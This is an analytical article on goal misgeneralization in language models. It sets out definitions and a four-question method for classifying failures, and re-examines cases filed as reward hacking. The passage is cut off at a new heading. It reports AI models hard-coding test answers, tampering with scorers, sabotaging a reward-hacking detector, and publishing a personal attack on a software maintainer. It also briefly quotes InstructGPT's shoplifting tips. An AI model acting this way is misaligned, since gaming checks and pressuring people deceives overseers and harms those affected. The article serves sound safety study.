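# Goal misgeneralization in deployed language models recorded under other failure labels

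## What goal misgeneralization is, and why so few cases are on record

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a situation its training did not cover. People have discussed the problem informally since at least 2016, and its present name dates from 2022. Safety researchers distinguish it from ordinary incompetence because a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. Most published examples involve small game-playing programs. Very few involve the large language models behind commercial chatbots and coding assistants, and the reason is unsettled.

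### The CoinRun agent

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

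The reward was correct throughout. The developers wanted the agent to get the coin, which was the intended goal, and it earned points only when it did. But in every training level the coin was at the end, so the agent could learn a proxy goal, a different goal that would have produced equally good behaviour in training.

Even in this simple game, finding out which proxy goal the agent had learned took a further experiment, because "run right" and "run to the wall" fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far, which favours "run right". The system's critic, a component that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

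The failure was also easy to reduce. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. The game's software already generated a wide range of levels, but the agent needed some in which running right wasn't enough to get the coin.

### Capability failures and faulty rewards

Two other failures can look much like goal misgeneralization from the outside. One is a capability failure, in which the system could not have done the intended task in that situation. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has memorised one route through a maze and gets stuck when it starts from a different square.

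In reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls specification gaming, training reinforces bad behaviour because the reward scores it highly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a system trained with human approval to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the human supervisors mistakenly rewarded it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward exploitation from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behaviour would score on the original reward. The claw trick counts as reward exploitation because it scores well, whereas an agent that runs past the coin scores nothing.

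Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sorts the three failures with two questions in a classification quiz:

| Failure | Incorrect training data? | Acting competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation (specification gaming) | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability failure | No | No |

Both questions can be answered only if someone knows what the developers wanted. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization if the developers wanted the agent to find lines, but it isn't a failure if they wanted it to find yellow things.

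More widely used definitions are looser. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a system that correctly follows an objective in training but applies it in unintended ways in a different environment. That wording does not require competence, so it includes cases that Krakovna's second question would exclude. Neither version sets out carefully enough the conditions a case has to meet.

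### What changes with language models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check determines the reward.

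Together these make up the training signal, meaning the data, rewards and ratings that shaped the model. One sentence can completely describe the training signal in CoinRun, but hardly anyone outside the company can describe a commercial model's at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most of the advanced models. Krakovna's first question, whether the training data were incorrect, therefore often has no public answer.

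Researchers can avoid this problem by building the whole case themselves. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question carried the tag A and refused when it carried the tag B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on tag-A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on tag-A questions but fell from 40% to zero on tag-B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the tag.

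The model could still have answered, so it had not lost the capability, and the reward had been correct. But Barzdukas and colleagues had planted both characters beforehand, and they do not expect their examples to closely resemble natural failures. The experiment shows that correct feedback can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### The low count

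In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) looked for cases by searching the literature, compiling a database and interviewing six researchers who work on AI risk, but no sceptics. Every example of goal misgeneralization she found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and she found no evidence of real-world harm. She also thought some of the demonstrations were crude because their test conditions differed so obviously from training. However, her account of CoinRun confuses it with a separate experiment in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze.

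For reward exploitation, by contrast, Hadshar could point to a public list of more than 70 examples and to deployed systems that had done harm. One was a healthcare screening tool that learned to predict the cost of care. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, so the tool rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

Hadshar offers several explanations for why so few cases are on record. The systems of the time may not have been goal-directed enough for the failure to appear, or may not have reasoned at a high enough level of abstraction. Researchers may also need better tools for inspecting a model's internals, because behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has learned a goal, or which one.

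A wrong goal can also look like incompetence. Hadshar describes a medical classifier that learns from its training images to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign that a tumour is malignant. It detects rulers very well but fails at detecting cancer on more varied images, so an observer who sees only the error rate will conclude that it is a poor classifier. She adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose learned goal is badly wrong in this way, which would keep the most flagrant cases out of any record of deployed failures.

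Of these explanations, the lack of goal-directed systems is the most out of date. Anthropic (2026) describes deployed agents that run a small shop or act for their users with broad permissions. If that lack had been the main reason no cases were on record in 2023, some should have started to appear by now.

Later publications still rely on the old examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains goal misgeneralization with the coin agent. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, cites CoinRun and two companion experiments from the same 2022 work as the most direct evidence available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the subject to behavioural examples in game-playing agents. None of these set out to count deployed cases, so their choice of examples is weak evidence that no such cases exist. Barzdukas and colleagues do cite a BBC report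 about deployed chatbots among instances of capable behaviour that conflicts with developers' intentions, but they do not trace the behaviour to its training.

One early candidate is InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, which gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues relay a conjecture that the model had learned from correct feedback to be informative, and carried that over to requests its developers wanted it to refuse. They call the example speculative. In the forum thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a participant with knowledge of the work recalls that this example needed no coaxing, unlike some of the others. InstructGPT was a product, so the number of deployed cases is zero or one, depending partly on whether a reader accepts the conjecture.

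### Three readings of the same record

Goal misgeneralization may be rare in language models. The CoinRun result lends this some support. If a few levels that separate the coin from the wall are enough to correct an agent, a model that has seen billions of examples may have seen the cases that separate most goals that matter. This argument has a gap, since CoinRun's levels were also varied, but not in the way that mattered. A failed attempt to find an example also suggests that the failure is rare. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a researcher's test of whether a model that summarises news would learn that real-world facts are important, and would then invent some when summarising essays that contained none. The model sometimes invented facts, but the general impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a goal. This was one informal test,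 recalled from memory.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that studies have not demonstrated that deployed frontier models hold persistent malign objectives. A proxy goal need not be persistent or malign, and running to the right is neither, so this reassuring statement has no bearing on how rare goal misgeneralization is.

Another possible explanation is that cases are on record under other names. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personalised attack on a volunteer software maintainer to make him change his mind after he rejected its proposed code. Anthropic presents this as a real-world warning sign of "agentic misalignment", a term that describes behaviour without specifying whether it came from a faulty reward, a goal learned from correct feedback or something in the agent's instructions. The *International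 AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls a chatbot that threatened a user misaligned, meaning that nobody intended its outputs, and assigns no cause. Research vocabulary has also been expanding. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization under the broader heading of unintended misgeneralization, alongside "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of material makes a model misbehave broadly.

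Perhaps few cases are on record because nobody was in a position to recognise one. Sheahan (2026), in OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures surface only across the full range of real use, however much testing came before. The person who encounters such a failure is then usually a customer, who can see that an answer is bad but not what the raters rewarded during training. The customer also has no test like the permeable wall for telling one proxy goal from another. Google DeepMind (2022) opened a public spreadsheet for examples and invited work on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, but outsiders would have needed information that only the developer held to contribute a deployed case.

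All of these could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what re-examining old failures will show. If goal misgeneralization is rare, nearly every case will have some other cause. If cases have been misfiled, a fair number should be convincing examples. If the failure is hard to recognize, most files will contain too little detail to decide either way, and a zero in a published count will mean very little.

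### Symptom labels and cause labels

Whether a case of goal misgeneralization can go unnoticed under another label depends on whether that label describes a symptom or a cause. Symptom labels describe what a failure looked like. They include hallucination (presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests). Cause labels, such as goal misgeneralization, reward exploitation and capability failure, give the reason for the failure.

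One event can correctly be labelled with both a symptom and a cause, just as a patient's notes can list both a fever and malaria. Suppose the news summariser had behaved as the researcher predicted, and had skilfully supplied facts because training had made factual content its goal. Its inventions would have been hallucinations caused by goal misgeneralization. If a model had produced the same inventions because it could not follow the essay, they would still have been hallucinations, but the cause would have been a capability failure. A log entry that said only "hallucination" would not show which of the two had happened.

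When labels name rival causes, people who choose different labels actually disagree about what happened. Hadshar reports Krakovna's view that, for some language-model examples, deciding between reward exploitation and a capability failure is a judgement call.

People use "reward hacking" to name both a cause and a behavior. Ngo and colleagues define it as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also applies it to shortcuts that score well on an evaluation, which a model might take for various reasons rooted in its training. A correct finding of reward hacking therefore points to a faulty reward as the explanation only if it uses the definition from Ngo and colleagues.

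If the people who keep a register file each event only once, under the heading that best describes what users saw, the register's published total for goal misgeneralization will be zero, no matter how many cases they file under other headings.

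## How to decide whether a failure is goal misgeneralization

A reader re-examining a failure recorded under another label needs a definition that lists its conditions separately. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, gives the fullest such definition and extends the idea from game-playing agents to any system that learns.

### The definition and its requirements

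Shah and colleagues explain that when several programs would score equally well in training, as in CoinRun, the program that results depends partly on chance and partly on the learning method's built-in tendencies, called inductive biases.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A model is *capable* of a task in some situation if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model, which is a short round of further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning.

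The newer definition added the condition about capability. Langosco and colleagues had required only that an agent act in a goal-directed way and fail to earn high reward. If an agent heads purposefully for the wrong place because it cannot reach the right one, this is a capability failure under the newer definition.

Shah and colleagues call their capability test provisional, and its weakness is that it does not define "quickly". Enough fine-tuning will teach a model things it could not do before, so a tester who allows too much can misclassify a capability failure as goal misgeneralization. They adapted the test from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, which more precisely requires that the technique draw out abilities latent in the model rather than add new ones. The Codex test for misalignment also requires that the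 model can distinguish situations in which users want different things. Shah and colleagues do not list this requirement separately, but their definition implies it, because a model that cannot tell harmful requests from innocent ones is not capable of refusing only the harmful ones.

In choosing examples, Shah and colleagues applied three requirements:

- Misgeneralization: training should make the model behave well in the training situation, and the model should then behave badly in deployment without any further tuning.
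- Robust capabilities: the model should visibly keep clear capabilities in deployment, despite the bad behaviour.
- Attributable goal: there should be some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible in deployment.

The requirement of robust capabilities is looser than the definition. Shah and colleagues suggest that one can interpret the medical classifier that looked for rulers as goal misgeneralization. The capability they list for it is detecting features in images, which it clearly kept. The definition, however, depends on whether brief tuning would have made the classifier good at finding tumours. When the two conflict, it is safer to use the definition, because a model that is still skilled at something may not have been able to do what its developers wanted.

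### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Shah and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective is the one they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is reward exploitation, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization.

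In CoinRun the design objective is a rule in the game's software, so anyone can check it. When people do the scoring, it can be hard to say what the design objective was. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that proposes changes to software, which programmers compare, merging the good ones. The system acquires the proxy goal of getting people to click "merge", and when it becomes powerful enough it steals money and bribes them to click. Everything that happened in training fits two descriptions of the design objective. If the objective was code that programmers judge to be good, this is goal misgeneralization, while if it was clicks, the bribed clicks meet it and the fault was in the reward.

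*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting such failures by considering only the rewards that the system received in training. If the system is no longer being trained when it misbehaves in a new situation, the score its behaviour would have earned there can't have helped cause that behaviour. The essay therefore separates failures caused primarily by incorrect training rewards from those caused primarily by inductive biases. In the imagined case, every proposal that earned a reward in training was useful, so the failure is goal misgeneralization. For CoinRun, this method gives the same answer as the test that Langosco and colleagues use, which is to score the bad behaviour on the original reward. People could still dispute which cause was primary when a slightly faulty reward and poor generalization both contributed.

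### Four questions for a single failure

These conditions can be turned into four questions, which expand the two in Krakovna's quiz. They are ordered so that an outsider can often make progress on the early ones, and many failures are ruled out before anyone needs the training records.

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | What rules the case out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developers intend? | Published guidelines, instructions to raters, the deployed prompt | Partly public; otherwise the developer or the business using the model | They intended this behaviour, so it is not a failure |
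| Could the model have done it? | Success after a reworded prompt, a few examples or brief fine-tuning | Anyone who can still run the same version | It could not, so this is a capability failure |
| Is the behaviour consistent with one other goal across varied cases? | Repeated runs, and new cases on which rival goals disagree | Anyone who can run many tests; the developer also has usage logs | No goal predicts the behaviour |
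| Would the training signal have rewarded this behaviour? | Training examples, ratings and reward scores | Usually only the developer | It would have, so this is reward exploitation |

Evidence of what the developers intended should date from before the failure, because after an embarrassing answer everyone will agree that the developers never wanted it. If nobody had written down the relevant rule or tried to teach it, the rule is a poor basis for calling the training correct.

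One success on the same input is strong evidence that the model is capable of the task. A failed attempt to coax a success from it is only weak evidence that it isn't, since another prompt might have worked. The tester should also consider whether the input was so strange that it disrupted the model, leaving it unable to do a task in that situation that it can do elsewhere.

A single transcript rarely shows whether an error is consistent. The tester needs to run the same input several times, because an error that changes with every run is hard to attribute to a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) typically uses at least 30 samples per question to separate consistent errors from scattered ones. A model can also make the same mistake every time because it lacks a fact, so the tester must also vary the cases in ways that separate the suspected goal from rival explanations.

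To assess the training signal, the tester should first check what happened in training. If the same behaviour was common there and earned high scores, the signal was at fault. If it was common but earned low scores, the model had not finished learning, and there was no new situation for it to misgeneralize to. The tester needs to ask how the signal would have scored the behaviour only if the situation was missing from training or very rare. The tester should record that answer as hypothetical.

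An experiment with Codex shows why this last question is necessary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, researchers placed three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The researchers thought confusion from the buggy examples was unlikely to be a large factor, since the public code Codex had trained on contained many similar mistakes.

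When Codex continued buggy code with more bugs, the failure was not goal misgeneralization, because the training signal rewarded that behaviour. Codex had learned by predicting how existing code continues, and after buggy code, more bugs are often the correct prediction. The fault was a mismatch between the ideal objective, which was useful code, and the design objective, which was likely code. An investigator would wrongly record goal misgeneralization if they considered only that users wanted working code, that Codex could write better code than it did, and that "continue in the same manner" describes its behaviour well.

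If one of the four questions has no answer, the case is undecided. It helps to record which question is unanswered, because missing ratings require a different inquiry from a missing transcript.

### Gopher and the redundant question

Shah and colleagues built one of their examples with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, asks for the value of any unknown, and gives the result once it has all the values. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers then gave the model expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

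Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" After the user supplied the 6, it answered correctly with 8. For 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8.

The intended behavior is written in the prompt, which allows expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and tells the system to give the value once all of them are known. There is also good evidence that Gopher was capable of this, since it did the sum correctly right after asking its needless question, and in the other cases it stopped asking and answered at the right point. A more direct test would be to add an example with no unknowns to the prompt and see whether the needless questions stop.

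Varying the number of unknowns helps to identify the proxy goal. "Ask two questions, then answer" fits all ten examples, but a model with that goal would ask a superfluous question when there is one unknown and answer too early when there are three. Gopher behaves correctly in both cases, which is evidence against that goal. Shah and colleagues describe the goal as asking the user at least once before answering, which fits the needless question as well as the necessary ones.

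Here the ten examples take the place of the training signal. None of them contained a redundant question, and the written description ruled such questions out. Gopher's behavior therefore passes all four questions in the test and counts as goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is in practice. They count few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, because their definition covers any process that learns a task from data. A sceptic might object that ten examples in a prompt are not training. If Shah and colleagues are right to count it, outsiders can examine one kind of deployed failure almost completely. A customer who writes a prompt with worked examples can examine all of those examples, although not the earlier training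 that also influenced how the model responded to them.

### InstructGPT and the shoplifting advice

InstructGPT is the possible deployed case from the previous section. One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3, the model OpenAI made InstructGPT from, continued with a list of similar questions. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical suggestions, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

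OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and this answer was harmful. A refusal would have been easier to write than the advice, so the only doubt about capability is whether the model could recognise which requests to refuse. Fine-tuning it briefly on a few refusals and then testing it on new requests would address that doubt. Shah and colleagues speculate that nearly all the questions in fine-tuning were innocuous. If so, the model could plausibly have learned the conjectured proxy goal of giving an informative answer. The transcript is consistent with this explanation, but a single transcript is not enough to confirm it.

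This case is hard to classify because the training signal may have rewarded the failure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that during training the company put helpfulness to the user first when its criteria conflicted, such as when a user requested a potentially harmful response. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The paper thus describes a gap between OpenAI's ideal objective and its design objective. If raters followed the training instructions, they may have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, in which case the failure would be reward exploitation.

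Shah and colleagues raise this alternative in a footnote. An InstructGPT author guessed, in personal communication with them, that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. They conclude that it is still unclear whether the InstructGPT example is goal misgeneralization.

Some evidence favours their conjecture that harmful questions were rare. OpenAI's raters marked whether answers gave harmful advice or encouraged violence or abuse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that categories like these came up too rarely among customers' prompts to show significant differences between models. Those were evaluation prompts, but they came from the same source as most of the training prompts. If hardly any harmful requests appeared in training, hardly any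 ratings of answers to them, good or bad, could have shaped the model. A test based on actual training rewards would then point towards goal misgeneralization even if raters would have approved of the advice, but a test based on how the answer would have scored could point the other way.

OpenAI could narrow this down by counting the harmful requests in its training data and looking up the ratings. Outsiders could only estimate how the original raters would have judged such requests, by giving new raters the original training instructions and asking whether they prefer the advice or a polite refusal. Until someone does either, InstructGPT should be entered as "undecided", because it is unclear which response the training signal favored.

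### Does every behaviour fit some goal?

A critic can object that almost any behaviour is consistent with some goal if the observer can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer succeeds at the task of giving that answer. The requirement of an attributable goal excludes trivial tasks, but Shah and colleagues do not define "trivial".

Their simplest example shows that many goals can fit the same behaviour. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer named Alice by weighting cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In the training examples she always picks a non-stop flight over one with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce her choices because the dislike of stops outweighs everything else. But when all the flights on offer are non-stop, an assistant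 with those weights chooses the most expensive night flight. Its behaviour also fits countless other sets of weights, such as 0.999, −5 and 2. Shah and colleagues reasonably dismiss these as irrelevant for their purposes, because they hardly differ from the learned set.

A goal proposed to explain a failure must predict the model's behaviour in new cases. The investigator fits the goal to some of the behaviour, writes it down, and then checks it on cases not used in the fitting. This check rules out goals invented to describe a single wrong answer, because they don't predict the next one.

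In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of check on 108 agents they had trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. They scored every object using three quarters of the pairings, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pairing. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents to have orderly preferences between such pairs.

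This shows that the test is workable and that unintended behaviour can pass it. But these were small maze agents, and the result was a ranking of objects by preference, which is often messier than a goal that can be stated in a sentence. A game-playing agent in the paper by Shah and colleagues also had a messy goal. Its training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always present, and it learned to collect shields against them. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward, though it was less single-minded about shields than it could have been. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. A mixed goal is acceptable if the investigator states the mixture in advance and it predicts what the model does next.

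### Behaviour and internal goals

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that the model behave as though it were pursuing a goal. The model need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. Hadshar's point that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has learned a goal therefore does not undermine the procedure. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization, a narrower idea in which the trained model searches for ways to achieve an objective that it represents explicitly.

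This makes the classification possible without access to a model's internals, but the conclusion is weaker. The definition ties goals to a setting, so a system's behaviour doesn't reveal a single goal that holds in every setting. For example, Gopher behaves as though its goal were to ask at least one question in arithmetic dialogues, but that is no reason to expect needless questions when it summarises a report. A behavioural classification is adequate for counting failures, but determining whether a model would resist correction, or pursue the same goal in a quite different setting, requires more evidence.

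### When raters disagree

The objection about human ratings is harder to answer. The definition assumes that the feedback was correct, but if raters were divided, there may have been no correct feedback. In the InstructGPT project, training raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of judgements. They may well have agreed less often about harmful requests, where the criteria conflicted.

OpenAI used the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. If a share p of raters prefers the shoplifting advice to a refusal, then in a perfectly fitted reward model the advice's score minus the refusal's is log(p/(1 − p)). An even split gives a difference of zero. The advice scores about 0.4 higher if 60% of raters prefer it, and about 0.4 lower if 40% do. A change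 in the mix of raters could therefore switch the training from weakly encouraging the bad behaviour to weakly discouraging it.

When raters disagree about a behaviour, a developer can partly resolve what training rewarded in two ways. If it has kept the reward model, it can use the model to score the behaviour, since the model always produces a definite number. The score shows what the training process would have rewarded, but not whether that signal was right. The developer can also compare the ratings with its written intention and describe the signal as mixed if a substantial minority of ratings went against it. Some cases will then have no single cause, and a count should include a separate category for them. If each one had to be classified as either reward exploitation or goal misgeneralization, the totals would depend on the habits of the person classifying them.

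### Evidence from controlled experiments

The problem would remain even if ratings were perfectly consistent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the definition and shows that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that capably pursues the different objective in other environments. The result gives no estimate of how often this happens.

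Controlled experiments can supply the information that deployed cases lack, because the researchers choose the goal and the rewards. In the main experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, with "Alice" and "Bob", the unwanted behaviour was a refusal. This is one weakness under the four questions, because a critic could call refusing a trivial task. In a variation, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, so it answered C when the right answer was B. Training on one set of questions again damaged performance on the other. This behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a model has to work out the right answer to miss it by exactly one letter. The small model could not always do so, and its accuracy did not fall to zero. The original version also worked on a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters.

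Another of their experiments resembles the capability test. They labelled questions with years and taught a model policies that stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. The model at first mostly refused questions marked 2025 or later. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions improved its answers for that year, and a further round on 2026 questions did the same for 2026. In both cases, training brought out an ability the model already had. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, but the researchers had built in that outcome, because none of the policies they taught the model answered those questions.

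Brown and Young trained most of their maze agents in two stages, with a different target object in each. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. If language models behave similarly, which these experiments cannot establish, a developer who checks only the last round of ratings could miss the stage that produced the proxy goal.

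## Re-examining cases filed as reward hacking or test special-casing

Reward hacking is the label most likely to hide cases of goal misgeneralization. A model that cheats on a task is usually competent and seems to be aiming at something, so two of the four questions are often already answered. The main remaining question is whether the training signal rewarded the cheating. The label doesn't answer it, because people use the label for two different things.

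### Reward exploitation and task gaming

Reward exploitation is a fact about a model's training, so only someone who knows the training reward can diagnose it.

Task gaming describes how a model behaves in use. Suppose a programmer gives a model five tests and asks for a function that sorts dates. The model returns code that checks for the five test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but can't sort anything else. This is test special-casing, and anyone who reads the code can identify it without knowing how the model came to behave that way.

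Exploiting the reward and gaming the task often coincide. If a training environment rewards passing tests and a model learns to special-case them, it does both. But either can occur alone. Suppose a chatbot's reward model slightly overvalues the word "genuinely", and the chatbot learns to put it in every other answer. The chatbot is exploiting the reward, although it has not cheated on any task a user gave it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 forum post, describes the opposite case, in which a model was trained only on honest solutions to programming problems and afterwards special-cased tests more often.

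When customers or outside evaluators report reward hacking, they are nearly always describing task gaming, because they can't see the training reward. A developer that has searched its training logs may use the same term to mean reward exploitation.

Developers' published figures on test special-casing also describe behaviour. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that both models hard-coded answers to tests about two-thirds less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The card for Claude Opus 4.1 included a set of impossible coding tasks but did not disclose how Anthropic had built or scored them, as *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) points out. A falling rate could mean that the developer repaired faulty rewards, or that it added training against cheating and left the original cause in place, so the fall doesn't help to classify the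 earlier cases.

### METR's 2025 report and its footnote

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, brought task gaming to wide attention in June 2025 with *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. METR gave models software engineering and AI research tasks and used a program to score the results. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of research engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% on HCAST, a larger and more varied set. One likely reason for the gap is that models could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. Zhong and colleagues cite an example from the report in which a model tampered with the function for telling the time to trick the scorer.

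METR also asked o3 whether its cheating had matched the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model could tell cheating from honest work. Recognising a cheat when asked about it is easier than noticing one during a long task, and the question itself is a hint that something was wrong.

A footnote in the report explains that "reward hacking" is a slightly odd name for this behavior, because METR's evaluations give the model no reward and METR does not use the scores to update it. METR therefore treats the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and kept cheating in evaluations that resembled its training.

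This is a plausible inference, but METR's evaluations could not confirm it, and correct rewards could have led to the same transcripts. Developers reward models for solving hard problems, and a model that keeps trying after several failures will solve more of them. Even if every one of those rewards went to an honest solution, the model could have learned to keep going until the score is good, and when honest methods run out, it may try tampering with the scorer. That would be goal misgeneralization, whereas the transcripts show reward exploitation if METR is right.

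The two explanations predict somewhat different behavior. If the cause is persistence, a model should cheat mainly where honest attempts have failed. If training rewarded cheating, the model should also cheat on tasks it could have done honestly, whenever cheating is quicker. This difference isn't decisive, since training may have rewarded cheating only on the hardest tasks, but outsiders can look for it without access to the training records.

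### Experiments with a faulty reward

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, for example by making its program exit before any test could fail, and the environments rewarded it as if it had succeeded. Because the researchers ran the training themselves, they could see both the cheats and the rewards, so there is little room to dispute that this was reward exploitation.

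The model also began to misbehave in ways that the environments had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. This sabotage is better recorded as a consequence of reward exploitation than as goal misgeneralization, because the model's feedback had been wrong since it first found a way to cheat. An investigator who asks only whether training rewarded sabotage may miss this and record goal misgeneralization. In earlier work, training on sycophancy led to reward tampering, which is also better recorded as a consequence of reward exploitation.

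The reward did not fully determine how far the misbehaviour spread. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not provide similar protection.

The design of *Shallow Beliefs* is useful for classification. The researchers made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect. A model could pass by stopping the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They also trained models on a version of the same environment with every loophole closed. If a model cheats after training with the loopholes but not after training without them, the faulty reward caused the cheating. They repeated the training four or five times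 per condition, which matters because separate reinforcement learning runs can turn out quite differently. A developer could make the same comparison to classify cheating in a product, but would have to pay for a second round of training.

A faulty reward doesn't always teach a model to cheat, however. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable scorer, and tried to get Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to cheat through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that these models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent cheats were honest but buggy attempts that passed because the tests were too weak to catch the bugs.

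EleutherAI then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't ask, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the scorer in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. The training signal was at fault for both models, because the examples were cheats, but only GPT-OSS 20B developed much of a general tendency to cheat. An investigator who finds a loophole in a training environment should therefore still check whether the model used it, and how often, before blaming the loophole for cheating elsewhere.

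### Cheating after training on honest answers

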